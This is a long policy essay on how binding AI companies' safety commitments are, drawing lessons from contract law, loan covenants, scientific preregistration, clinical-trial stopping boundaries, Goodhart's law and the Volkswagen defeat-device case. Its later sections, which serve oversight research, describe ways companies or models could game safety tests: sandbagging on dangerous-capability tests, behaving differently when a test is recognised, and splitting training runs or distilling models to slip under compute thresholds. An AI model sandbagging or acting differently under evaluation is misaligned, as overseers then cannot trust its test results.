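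The parties to a contract can also agree beforehand which breaches are serious. New Jersey Courts' *Claims of Breach* (1998), a model set of jury instructions, describes a case in which Dunkin' Donuts ended a franchise because the franchisee had under-reported its sales, which the contract listed as a ground for termination. The state's supreme court enforced the clause and held that the franchisee had no right to compensation for losing the business. Under a clause like this, a jury only has to decide whether the under-reporting happened.

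A party to a contract often has to judge a breach for itself before any court does, for example when deciding whether to stop paying. The judge in *Walker & Co. v. Harrison* (extract from Chicago-Kent College of Law) warns that this decision is "fraught with peril". If a party wrongly decides that the other side's breach was material and withdraws from the contract, it commits a material breach itself. That risk gives it a reason to be careful, whereas an AI company that wrongly decides it has kept a voluntary commitment usually faces no later judge and no penalty for the mistake.

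Contracts also have a promisee, someone who received the promise and can sue over it. With voluntary commitments, most of the people a model puts at risk never made an agreement with the company. The new state laws partly fill this gap by letting an attorney general sue. If one did, the court's interpretation of one framework could help settle the meaning of many others.

### Choosing which terms to make precise

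*Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2006) extends the reasoning about cost from laws to contracts. The parties can spend money negotiating exact terms at the start or proving in court later what a vague term required. A court decides whether someone kept a promise by relying on proxies, which are facts that indicate they did. The parties choose the proxy themselves when they write a precise term and leave the choice to the court when they write a vague one.

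If a contract requires a widget that weighs ten pounds, a court settling a dispute over the weight only has to decide whose evidence to believe. If the contract requires a widget of "merchantable" quality, the court also has to decide whether weight matters and how much compared with other features.

Scott and Triantis point out that businesses routinely use vague terms in contracts, although some economists have predicted that they would avoid them because courts can't easily verify compliance. In a library of 24,965 contracts, about 53 percent contained "reasonable" terms and 17 percent contained "best efforts" terms. Vague terms save the parties from negotiating over many events that will never happen. The parties pay for a judgement only about the event that does happen, and may avoid even that cost by settling.

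According to Scott and Triantis, parties to a contract use precise terms for proxies that are likely to stay accurate whatever happens, and vague terms where the best proxy depends on later events. A report's publication date will mean the same thing in three years, but a benchmark score probably won't, because models may saturate the benchmark or memorise its answers. So a company has good reason to fix its publication dates precisely and to be more cautious about fixing a score as the final test of a dangerous capability.

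The parties can also control back-end costs by deciding who has to prove what. For example, if a shipper shows that goods were in good condition when the first carrier took them and damaged when the last carrier delivered them, US law presumes that the damage happened while the last carrier had them, unless that carrier proves otherwise. One justification is that the carrier knows more than the shipper about what happened on its part of the journey.

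AI companies have a similar advantage over outsiders. A commitment could treat a capability threshold as crossed once a model passes an indicative threshold, unless the company shows otherwise. The description of the capability would still be vague, but weak evidence would no longer favour the company. Anthropic's practice of treating a threshold as crossed when it can't rule out the danger has much the same effect, except that Anthropic itself decides whether its proof is good enough.

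Thomas, in *Rational Contract Design*, objects that theories of this kind ignore how negotiators withhold information and try to reduce their own costs rather than the total. Thomas also argues that nobody could fully compare the costs and benefits of every term, and proposes a simple decision tree for choosing between vague and precise wording. The point about self-interest applies more strongly to safety frameworks, because an AI company writes its framework alone, whereas in a contract the other side's lawyer can object to a clause.

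### Loan covenants and the power to waive

Loan agreements can combine a precise trigger with a flexible response. Besides promising to repay, a borrower often accepts covenants, which are promises about how it will run its business or how healthy its finances will remain. Suppose a company borrows $100 million and promises to keep its debt below four times its annual earnings. If it earns $30 million, its debt is about 3.3 times earnings. If earnings fall to $24 million, the ratio rises to about 4.2, and the company has broken the covenant even if it has made every payment on time.

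The consequences of a breach depend on what else the parties agreed. In an example from the Restatement, someone borrows $10,000, promises to repay it in ten monthly instalments and misses the first four. Without a clause that provides for more, the lender can claim only those four instalments. Lenders therefore often add an acceleration clause, which makes the rest of the debt due after a breach or lets the lender demand it.

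A lender with this right can instead waive the breach, perhaps for a fee, or renegotiate the loan by raising the interest rate or limiting new borrowing. If it expects the borrower's earnings to recover, it has little reason to push a paying customer into bankruptcy. If it thinks the borrower is failing, it can act before the money runs out.

The covenant works much like an indicative threshold. A borrower with a high ratio may still repay, just as a model with a high test score may not be dangerous. But because the lender can excuse a harmless breach, the parties can set a strict limit and tolerate some false alarms. They can quickly establish that the borrower crossed the limit, then use their judgement to decide how to respond.

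Even financial ratios require some interpretation. Scott and Triantis note that different accounting principles can produce different figures for profits and costs, so a careful lender defines "earnings" in the contract. Accountants have long-established ways of measuring profits and costs, but AI developers have no comparable convention for turning several test results into a finding about a model's capabilities.

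The larger difference is who can grant the waiver. The borrower needs consent from the lender, whose own money is at risk. An AI company that crosses its own limit can decide that the result doesn't matter, or amend the limit. A company could more easily accept a strict threshold if it could ask an outside body for a waiver, and that threshold would be much harder to ignore than one the company can waive itself.

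### When to move from principles to rules

Schuett and colleagues advise starting mostly with principles, their term for standards, and moving towards rules later. This advice assumes that people still understand the risks of frontier AI poorly, that many safety practices are new and that developers are in the best position to improve them. It also depends on regulators who supervise developers closely and quickly build up their own expertise.

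For each requirement, Schuett and colleagues ask who should specify it and how specific it should be, at most. They apply these questions to nine safety practices, including model evaluations, security controls, reporting of vulnerabilities and labels for AI-generated material. Considering the practices separately makes sense because knowledge about some grows faster than knowledge about others.

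By late 2026, there was a good case for firmer rules about what companies must report and when. Companies had published model cards for years, and disputes such as the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro had shown which deadlines were missing. The case for a fixed test of whether AI can automate research was weaker. Anthropic had changed its own definition of that threshold more than once in 2026, so a legislature that copied one version into law might soon have had to replace it.

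A legislature can leave the detailed rules to an official body. In the arrangement Hart described, the legislature sets a broad standard, such as "safe systems of work", and the body decides what each industry must do after studying it and hearing the arguments. Penalties can wait until the body has written its rules, so that companies know beforehand what would break the law. New York has adopted part of this arrangement. A state office will be able to make the RAISE Act more specific, but the attorney general can seek fines under the Act's broad wording before the office has done so.

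Principles may also stay in place longer than they should. A company that benefits from vague wording has little reason to ask for a rule, and an understaffed regulator may not examine enough cases to write a good one. If regulators lack the resources to apply the principles, companies will in practice apply them instead, with the same bias that made the standard so expensive in the earlier example. Legislators could extend California's yearly review of its definitions to words such as "material" and "appropriate", and the review could consider whether there have been enough cases to replace any of them with a rule.

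## What preregistration in science shows about binding oneself in advance

A scientist who runs an experiment usually also decides what it shows, much as an AI company decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold. To limit this freedom, many researchers in medicine and psychology now preregister their studies by recording their hypotheses, the outcomes they will measure and their planned analysis in a dated public document before they see the data. Other researchers have since checked whether these plans changed the results and whether scientists kept to them.

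### How choices made after the test can produce a finding

Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant if a result at least as extreme would occur no more than 5 percent of the time when there is no real effect. This should limit false findings to 5 percent of studies where no effect exists. But *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed that false findings become far more common when researchers are flexible about how they collect, analyse and report their data.

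Simmons and colleagues found evidence that listening to a song made people younger, which is impossible. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, and then gave their dates of birth. After adjusting for the ages of the students' fathers, the researchers found that the Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, a statistically significant difference. The students were real and the statistical methods were legitimate, but the researchers had left themselves enough choices to find a combination that produced a significant result.

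They also simulated 15,000 experiments on random numbers for each scenario and counted how often a researcher with certain freedoms would find at least one significant result.

| What the researcher is free to choose | Chance of a false finding |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
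| Whether to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| Outcome and sample size | 14.4% |
| Outcome, sample size and gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Replication Index's blog post *False False Positive Psychology* (2021) objects that the highest figure requires a researcher to combine all four practices in every study, which its author considers fraud. That is a good reason not to conclude that 61 percent of psychology is wrong. But a researcher who uses only two of the practices, choosing the outcome and the sample size, already has almost three times the stated error rate.

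Simmons and colleagues looked at roughly 30 articles to see how psychologists discarded reaction times that were too fast to be genuine. Some dropped the fastest 2.5 percent, while others dropped anything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. Each choice is defensible, so a researcher can honestly settle on the one that happens to give a significant result.

A company that interprets its threshold after seeing the test results has similar choices. It can count a model's average attempt or its best one, use one scaffold or another, and decide that a test was flawed. Suppose a model has crossed a threshold, and the company has five defensible ways to analyse the results, each with a 10 percent chance of wrongly placing the model below the threshold. If the five were independent, at least one would make that error about 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^5). In practice their errors would be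 correlated, so the figure would be lower, but still above 10 percent.

The comparison with science is imperfect because researchers and companies usually hope for different results. A researcher usually hopes to find an effect, which a small or careless experiment is likely to miss, whereas a company usually hopes to find that its model is not dangerous, and a weak test can produce that result. To bind a company, a plan therefore has to specify in advance how hard the testers will try to bring out the model's abilities, as well as how they will interpret the scores.

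### What a researcher fixes in advance

Preregistration became routine in medicine first. In *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*, Chambers and Tzavella (2022) trace it to a 1997 US law that required researchers to register certain trials and led to the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000. By 2005, an international committee of medical journal editors would publish a trial only if its researchers had registered it.

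The plan has to be stored where the researcher can't quietly change it. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked psychologists' plans in *Comparing dream to reality*, looking for a permanent, read-only, time-stamped document on a third party's site. They had to set aside four plans because they couldn't tell which document was the final version.

A clinical trial's plan names a primary outcome, the measurement that determines whether the trial succeeds. It might be the number of patients who have a heart attack within five years. Researchers can measure other things too, but a good result on one of them doesn't make a failed trial a success.

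The plan also contains an analysis rule, which covers how many people to recruit, whom to exclude and which statistical test to run. The rule can be fairly arbitrary. Simmons and colleagues would accept collecting as much data as possible before the end of the semester, because "the rule itself is secondary" to choosing it beforehand and reporting it.

Researchers may still depart from the plan if they record the deviation, which lets readers judge whether it mattered. Under CONSORT, a widely used set of guidelines for reporting trials, researchers should list any change they made to the outcomes after the trial began, with reasons. Claesen and colleagues describe a team that planned to study 80 children, recruited one too many by mistake, and said so in the article. Another team excluded four participants for a reason that wasn't in its plan, and reported that including them would not have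 changed any of its results.

Ordinary preregistration doesn't require anyone else to approve the plan, but for a Registered Report, a journal sends the plan to reviewers before the researchers collect the data. If the reviewers and editor are satisfied, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the outcome, provided the researchers follow the plan and interpret the results fairly. Once the results are in, reviewers check whether the researchers did this, but they can't reconsider whether the method was sound.

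Registered Reports remove much of the motive for skewing the analysis, because disappointing results get published too. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists, researchers can also make only minor changes to the protocol and need the editor's approval for them. An AI company can revise its safety framework without any outsider's approval.

### Whether advance plans change the results

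In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) collected 55 large heart research trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 of them (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 trials published in 2000 or later had been registered in advance, and only 2 of them (8 percent) showed a benefit.

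Registration may not have caused this drop. Every earlier trial was unregistered and every later one was registered, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute had become more involved in running trials. Kaplan and Irvin found that about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods, which rules out a change in placebo use as the explanation, but they don't claim to have shown that registration caused the drop.

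They found that researchers in 12 of the 25 registered trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If those researchers had been free to choose the outcome afterwards, almost half of the registered trials could have looked like successes, which is close to the rate before 2000. This is their most useful finding because it compares outcomes within the same trials, so it doesn't depend on how medicine changed between the two periods.

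In psychology, Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared Registered Reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles, looking at the first hypothesis tested in each. It was supported in 96 percent of the ordinary articles and 44 percent of the Registered Reports, as van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) report in *Preregistration in practice*.

Chambers and Tzavella suggest two reasons for caution. Authors who know that a journal will publish their study anyway may test riskier hypotheses, and the format may attract people who were already careful. Part of the gap also comes from the journals, which can reject an ordinary article for a disappointing result but not a Registered Report. So the figures don't show how much of the gap comes from researchers analysing their data more strictly.

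Preregistration without advance review has a weaker record. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 preregistered psychology studies, none of them Registered Reports, with 193 unregistered studies on related topics from the same years. On average, 69 percent of results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68 percent in the others. But the preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 people against 116, and were more than twice as likely to include a calculation of the sample size needed.

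Larger samples make real effects easier to detect, which could have hidden a drop in false positives, but adjusting for sample size did not change the result. How the team counted results may matter more. For the unregistered studies, the team counted nearly every result in the results section, including minor ones, whereas Scheel and colleagues counted only the first hypothesis. Researchers also chose whether to preregister, so the preregistered and unregistered studies may have differed in other ways.

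These studies give little reason to expect much from a dated plan alone. The large differences appeared where a journal or a government funder, not just the researcher, had a say in the plan or the publication. A company that published its test plan but remained the only judge of whether it had followed the plan would be closer to the 193 preregistered studies.

### Whether researchers keep to their plans

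For six weeks in 2015, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues checked every trial published in five leading medical journals against its original plan (*COMPare*, 2019). Of the 67 trials, 58 had undeclared discrepancies. The trials' researchers reported 76 percent of the planned primary outcomes correctly, and they added a total of 365 outcomes without saying that these were new.

All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, so Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter for each misreported trial to the journal that had published it. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all of theirs.

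The editors' replies resemble the arguments that AI companies make about their commitments. *The New England Journal of Medicine* wrote that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, despite being on the list. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* argued that the discrepancies in one trial didn't justify changing its interpretation, in effect claiming that the breach was immaterial. *The New England Journal of Medicine* pointed out that any interested reader could compare the article with the plan. That was true where the plan was public, but the comparison took Goldacre and colleagues one to seven hours per trial, and only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol dated from before the trial began.

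One trial had three different sets of planned outcomes, recorded in two registries and a protocol from the same period. Researchers with several plans can later point to whichever best fits their results. OpenAI has a similar freedom as long as its two frameworks impose different duties for the same danger.

Goldacre and colleagues followed their own advice by disclosing that two of their outcomes weren't in their original protocol. They also published their raw assessments, which let others find two errors among 756 discrepancies.

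Psychologists did no better than the medical researchers. Claesen and colleagues examined studies that earned a "Preregistered" badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Of the 27 whose plans were accessible and detailed enough to check, 2 followed the plan completely and 1 disclosed every deviation. The other 24 had at least one deviation that the authors hadn't fully disclosed, most often in the statistical analysis or the rules for excluding data.

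A deviation isn't evidence of cheating, since some authors had followed a reviewer's suggestion or made a typing error in the plan, and others had left out details they thought too obvious to mention. After hearing from the authors, Claesen and colleagues changed 14 of their 162 assessments. Eight disagreements remained, mostly about whether a sample slightly larger or smaller than the number in the plan counted as a deviation.

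Claesen and colleagues also gave authors the benefit of the doubt when a plan was too vague to show whether they had departed from it, so vague plans looked better than they deserved. Authors who had specified everything were more exposed to criticism than those who had specified little, just as a company with a precise safety framework gives the attorney general more to enforce.

These were early attempts, and Claesen and colleagues expected researchers to improve with practice. But in *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024) assessed 300 studies and found no clear change over time. Plans often lacked the detail needed to carry out the study, and undisclosed deviations were frequent. More comprehensive templates tended to produce better plans, so a standard form with a field for each choice may help more than relying on researchers' good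 intentions.

### A fixed plan for a poor test

A researcher can follow a plan exactly and still learn nothing if the experiment is badly designed. Claesen and colleagues defend deviations on these grounds, arguing that sticking to a seriously flawed plan makes the study worse. If a company announces that it will use a certain benchmark and then finds that the model has memorised the answers, it could keep to the plan and have no deviation on record, but the score would be meaningless.

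This objection is especially strong for AI because the tests are immature. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists practical thresholds for unacceptable risk among the things researchers still have to develop. It adds that established evaluation methods can't provide high-confidence assurances about a model's worst-case risks. Preregistering such a method would commit the company to a way of interpreting the result, but it wouldn't make the result more informative.

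Review before the test can help with this, because reviewers of a Registered Report can ask for a better design while it can still be changed. Reviewers of an AI company's plan could object that the testers intended to give the model too few attempts. But they couldn't supply a good measure of a capability that nobody yet knows how to measure.

### Stopping boundaries in clinical trials

Clinical trials also provide a model for combining a fixed number with later judgement. Researchers who check their data as they go are more likely to find an effect that isn't there. In another simulation by Simmons and colleagues, a researcher started with 10 people per group, tested the results each time one more person was added to each group, and stopped when the result was significant or each group had 50 people. This produced a false finding 22 percent of the time. But doctors can't wait until the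 end of a long trial to look at the data, because the treatment may be killing patients, or may work so well that it would be wrong to withhold it from the others.

Statisticians therefore plan a limited number of looks at the data and set a stopping boundary, which defines how strong a result must be to justify ending the trial early. With five planned looks, the commonly used O'Brien–Fleming boundary requires the difference between the groups, divided by its standard error, to reach about 2.04 × √(5/*k*) at look *k*. The table gives the equivalent p-values, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least that extreme if the treatment had no effect.

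| Share of the planned data collected | p-value needed to cross the boundary |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.000005 |
| 40% | 0.0013 |
| 60% | 0.0084 |
| 80% | 0.023 |
| 100% | 0.041 |

These limits keep the chance of a false finding across all five looks at 5 percent. Using the ordinary limit of 0.05 each time would raise it to about 14 percent. The limit is strictest at the start, when a few patients could account for a large difference.

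Crossing the boundary doesn't normally end the trial automatically. An independent data monitoring committee, usually made up of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the treatment, examines the interim results, which the people running the trial generally can't see. The committee might recommend continuing despite a crossing if side effects were starting to appear, or stopping without one if patients were being harmed. The sponsor usually makes the formal decision, but it would have trouble justifying ignoring the committee.

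PREVENT, one of the two successful later trials in Kaplan and Irvin's collection, shows why judgement is needed. Researchers stopped the trial, which was on recurrent blood clots in the veins, early because the treatment was working on the primary outcome. Deaths didn't differ significantly between the groups at that point, but Kaplan and Irvin note that full follow-up might have revealed a benefit there too. Nobody could tell from a p-value for blood clots whether learning about deaths was worth leaving some patients on the inferior treatment, so someone had to make that judgement.

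OpenAI's indicative thresholds work similarly, except that a trial's boundary is in its protocol and people independent of the sponsor interpret any crossing.

### Preregistered tests of AI models

Academics can preregister an experiment on an AI model as they would any other, and some do. But there is no well-known case of a developer publishing a full test plan for a release decision, running the tests, and then reporting every departure from the plan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't promise to do this in their frameworks.

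Companies have used parts of preregistration. Anthropic had a rule for interpreting its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.5, but it reported the rule along with the results, so outsiders had to take its word that the rule came first. In 2025, xAI went further and published its limit on dishonesty about a week before it released Grok Code Fast 1, though it may already have tested the model. It later claimed that the limit didn't cover coding models. In a scientific study, that would be an unplanned exclusion, one of the most common deviations that Claesen and colleagues found.

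Even if outsiders had a plan to check against, they would struggle to check many companies' tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, says that developers often present these tests in the style of scientific papers, yet some significantly modify a published benchmark without clearly explaining the changes. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard's 23 criteria to recent reports. At least one report fully met 8 of the criteria, and at least one partly or fully met 16, but the reporting of any single test was usually much worse. For one set of long-form questions on biological risk, OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 8 of the 22 criteria that applied.

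Some obstacles are particular to AI. A company that published its test questions in advance could end up training the model on them. Researchers who submit Registered Reports can keep an approved protocol private for a time, and a company could do the same by having an outside body hold its plan until the tests were over. Ensuring that nobody has seen the data is harder. Staff may have used a model for weeks before the formal tests, so when they write the plan they can often guess which tests it will pass.

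Developers also object that tests chosen in advance may miss new dangers, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for moving away from them in 2024. Preregistration allows for this, because researchers can run any further analysis if they label it exploratory. Readers then give it less weight than a planned test, since the researchers might have tried many analyses and reported the most exciting one.

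In a safety decision, the weight given to unplanned evidence should depend on which way it points. OpenAI's new test for Astra suggested more danger, a result the company had little reason to seek. The answers to follow-up questions in Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6 suggested less danger, so they deserve more suspicion. But Anthropic disclosed the original answers, as a good deviation record would, so readers could see how much the final count depended on the follow-up.

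## Rigid criteria and gaming: weighing the costs

A company that fixes its tests in advance is less able to fool itself, but it may have to call a harmless lapse a breach. Its staff may also find ways to pass the tests without making the model safer. Vague wording lets a company excuse harmless lapses, but companies can exploit it too.

### What four shortfalls show about flexibility

In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic took the four shortfalls in its 2024 compliance review as a sign that its policies should be more flexible, but not all four support that conclusion.

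| Shortfall | Anthropic's explanation | Would flexibility have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests finished three days late | Staff used the time to improve the tests | Yes, though a week's grace would have been enough |
| Placeholder tasks for testing autonomy replaced | The new tasks were a better measure of work that takes an expert two to eight hours | Partly, but the main problem was unclear wording |
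| Some basic techniques for getting the best out of a model left out | An internal report disclosed the gap, and a large underestimate was unlikely | No, a stricter checklist would have |
| Sixfold safety margin not established | Its methods could not predict the margin with confidence | Perhaps, since nobody could measure what the policy required |

The three-day delay was trivial. If the effective scale of Anthropic's models grew ninefold a year, as in the company's later illustration of normal progress, it would grow by less than 2 percent in three days. Sixfold growth would take almost ten months at that rate, so a mistake about the margin could hide far more danger than the delay.

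The missing techniques could matter just as much. A model with a 20 percent chance of solving each task on one attempt would solve about 89 percent of the tasks at least once in ten independent attempts, well above a threshold of half the tasks. Anthropic judged the risk minimal partly because its tests still showed that its models were far enough from the thresholds, but two of the shortfalls were weaknesses in those tests.

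Karnofsky makes a broader case for flexibility in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his defence of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. He calls a rigid commitment a "double-edged sword" because whether it makes the wrong thing or the right thing harder to do depends on how well its authors predicted the future. For example, the ASL-3 security standard led staff to concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave the company's network. Karnofsky thinks the limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small improvements that would have helped against other kinds of attack.

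Karnofsky also gives evidence on the other side. Anthropic's researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks, and many departments with other priorities had to help deploy them. He isn't sure the result was worth the effort, but he believes Anthropic wouldn't have achieved it without something like the old policy. Under a looser policy, a busy team could probably have postponed the work.

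A reader commenting on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong copy of the 2024 announcement, thought a year's experience should have made the company's commitments clearer. The first version's trigger for autonomy was a model passing "at least 50% of the tasks", but the reader complained that the second version's trigger depended on an internal process the policy hardly described. The reader withdrew two other criticisms after someone pointed out that the first version hadn't fully specified its tests either.

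The review is better evidence for careful drafting than for flexibility. Anthropic could have allowed a short grace period, stated when staff could replace a test, and listed the techniques they had to use. Only the safety margin clearly needed a looser promise until somebody found a way to measure it.

### What happens to a measure under pressure

Gaming a criterion means satisfying its wording while defeating its purpose. The best-known explanation is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a pattern in data usually breaks down once people try to use it to control something. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the idea and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. The usual version today is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

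*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems with AI agents, describes four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished:

- In regressional Goodhart, the measure matches the goal imperfectly, so choosing the best score partly means choosing luck or some other irrelevant factor. A coach who picks basketball players only by height will get some tall people who play badly.
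- In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. Scores on short coding tasks might indicate research ability among weak models and reveal little about very strong ones.
- In causal Goodhart, changing the measure doesn't change the goal. Careful companies may write long safety reports, but making a careless company write a longer report won't make it careful.
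- In adversarial Goodhart, someone deliberately exploits the gap between the measure and the goal.

The first mechanism can defeat a safety test even if nobody cheats. Suppose a company trains ten equally dangerous versions of a model, each with a true score of 50 on a test of dangerous abilities, and may release any version that scores below 45. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 4, there is about a two in three chance that at least one version will pass. The company could then release that version and meet the limit without reducing the danger.

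El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the probability of very large gaps between the measure and the goal. This makes it hard to predict how badly a safety test will fail under pressure, since testers have rarely seen the largest gaps.

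### Volkswagen and the published test

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certified Volkswagen's Jetta diesel to a standard of 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, according to the EPA's *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations*. Testers ran the cars through a published sequence of speeds on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place.

In 2006, Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for stricter US limits, and found that they couldn't meet those limits and still attract enough buyers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they wrote software that recognised the published test sequences. During a test, the car kept its emissions within the limit. On the road, the software cut back the emission controls, and the car emitted up to 40 times the limit, or up to 2.8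 grams per mile. The previous US standard allowed 1.25 grams, less than half that amount.

Around 2012, parts in the cars began to fail, and the engineers suspected that running in test mode was putting too much stress on the exhaust system. In 2014, they changed the software so that the cars started in road mode, and improved its test detection by using the angle of the steering wheel. Volkswagen told regulators that the update was meant to improve durability and emissions.

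By the laboratory test alone, about 590,000 cars in the United States met the emissions limit. But the Clean Air Act also bans devices that bypass, defeat or disable a required part of a car's emission controls. That ban covered software that monitored the steering wheel, whether or not its drafters had foreseen it. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in penalties, on top of earlier US settlements worth $15.7 billion.

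The ban made the software illegal, but exposing it took a different kind of test. Researchers at West Virginia University drove the cars on real roads and in 2014 published results that differed greatly from the laboratory figures. Regulators then questioned Volkswagen for more than 18 months. The Congressional Research Service's *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* notes that the EPA tested only a few dozen vehicles a year in its laboratory. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the agency announced in September 2015 that it would screen for defeat devices. By early November it had accused Volkswagen of using them in a second group of engines.

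A broad ban also has costs, as a British case showed. About 1.6 million people sued carmakers including Mercedes-Benz, Ford and Renault, claiming that their diesel cars contained illegal defeat devices. The sample cars dated from 2012 to 2017, but the court didn't rule on what the ban meant for them until July 2026. In the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), the judge held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and be intended to make the emissions controls work better during it. It wasn't enough that the controls worked less well on the road. Only two of the 38 allegations succeeded, according to Transport Topics' *Carmakers defeat most allegations in U.K. dieselgate case*.

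The EU's highest court had read the ban broadly in December 2020. It also refused to let carmakers justify a defeat device on the grounds that it kept the engine from ageing or clogging, as Sidley's *European Court of Justice Ruling on Defeat Devices in Diesel Vehicles* (2021) explains. The High Court acknowledged that on a different reading of "defeat device" it would have found more of them, including some in cars from every lead manufacturer, though most allegations would still have failed. In October 2026, the court refused the claimants permission to appeal, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026).

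The effect of such a ban depends heavily on who has to prove what. The High Court considered that claimants would have to prove that a device made the controls less effective, and found none of the ways of measuring this entirely satisfactory. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2011) puts more of the burden on the manufacturer, who must show, if the EPA investigates a design, that it doesn't "unnecessarily reduce" the emission control seen in the official tests. The American approach would suit AI better, because AI companies, like these manufacturers, hold most of the evidence.

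### Gaming in AI, documented and possible

Other industries have also fitted their products to tests. Some smartphones run software that boosts their performance during common benchmarks, according to *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025). In the closest documented case in AI, Meta submitted a model called "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" in April 2025 to LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by having visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The model briefly ranked second, but Meta released a different version of Maverick to the public.

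Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, compares this with Volkswagen because in both cases people got a different product from the one that earned the good result. LMArena said it had expected Meta to interpret its rules differently, and changed the rules. The label "Experimental" at least hinted that the version was unusual, whereas Volkswagen lied to regulators for years.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on the same site before releasing Llama 4. A few companies could test many versions and choose which score to publish. If 27 versions were equally good, luck alone would make the best score about two standard deviations too high on average. The study also found that access to the site's data could improve a model's results on a related test by up to 112 percent, so developers could train towards the ranking.

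In these cases, companies sought high scores on a ranking that imposed no safety obligations. It is much less clear whether companies have gamed safety thresholds.

| Way of gaming | What companies have done | What remains a possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy tests | Developers choose most of their own safety tests | Choosing a test because a dangerous model would look harmless on it |
| Weak elicitation | Anthropic left basic techniques out of some tests in 2024, and disclosed it | Leaving them out to keep a score low |
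| Splitting or relabelling | Google called a public release "experimental", and xAI said its dishonesty limit didn't cover a coding model | Dividing a training run, or changing a model's name, to escape a duty |
| Training towards a test | Models have memorised benchmark answers, and developers have fitted models to LMArena's ranking | Teaching a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities while it keeps the abilities |

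In most rows, the difference between the two columns is motive, which outsiders can rarely establish. The Justice Department learned through a criminal investigation why Volkswagen's engineers had written their software. Outsiders who see only a low score can't tell whether a company's testers were careless, short of time or trying to avoid a threshold.

A developer could get around limits on computing power by splitting up a training run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes dividing a run into smaller jobs at several cloud providers, so that none of them sees the total. Newer training methods make this easier because the parts need to exchange results less often. When INTELLECT-1 was trained over the internet, the parts exchanged results only once every 38 minutes.

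A developer could also train a large model, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) warns that the smaller model might have much of the ability of a model above the legal threshold while staying below it. For example, a large model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would exceed California's threshold, but a smaller one trained with 4 × 10^25 would not, though it would still exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25. Whether this works depends heavily on whether regulators check unreleased models. Companies also use distillation to make models cheaper to run, so a regulator couldn't treat every distilled model as an evasion.

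Models themselves may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Ferrara warns, even if nobody at the company intended it.

### How companies can game loose wording

Volkswagen's engineers needed elaborate software and years of concealment to get around a numerical emissions limit. If the law had only required "acceptable" emissions, the company could have argued openly that its cars complied. People who argue this way may sincerely believe what they say. In mock lawsuits, people who play the claimant tend to predict a larger award than people who play the defendant, even when both read the same file.

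*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) looked for a similar bias in AI models by giving them documents about three ambiguous safety problems. In one, workplace accidents rose from one to two to four over three quarters, but the company's safety coordinator noted that the total was still too low to report. The study found that instructions to pursue profit could lead models to handle such cases badly, though every model raised the alarm about unmistakable dangers, such as an immediate fire hazard, whatever its instructions. Because the study tested language models, it is only suggestive about how executives would behave. But in all three scenarios an expert inside the company offered an innocent explanation, and a company with an unwelcome test result can usually find one too.

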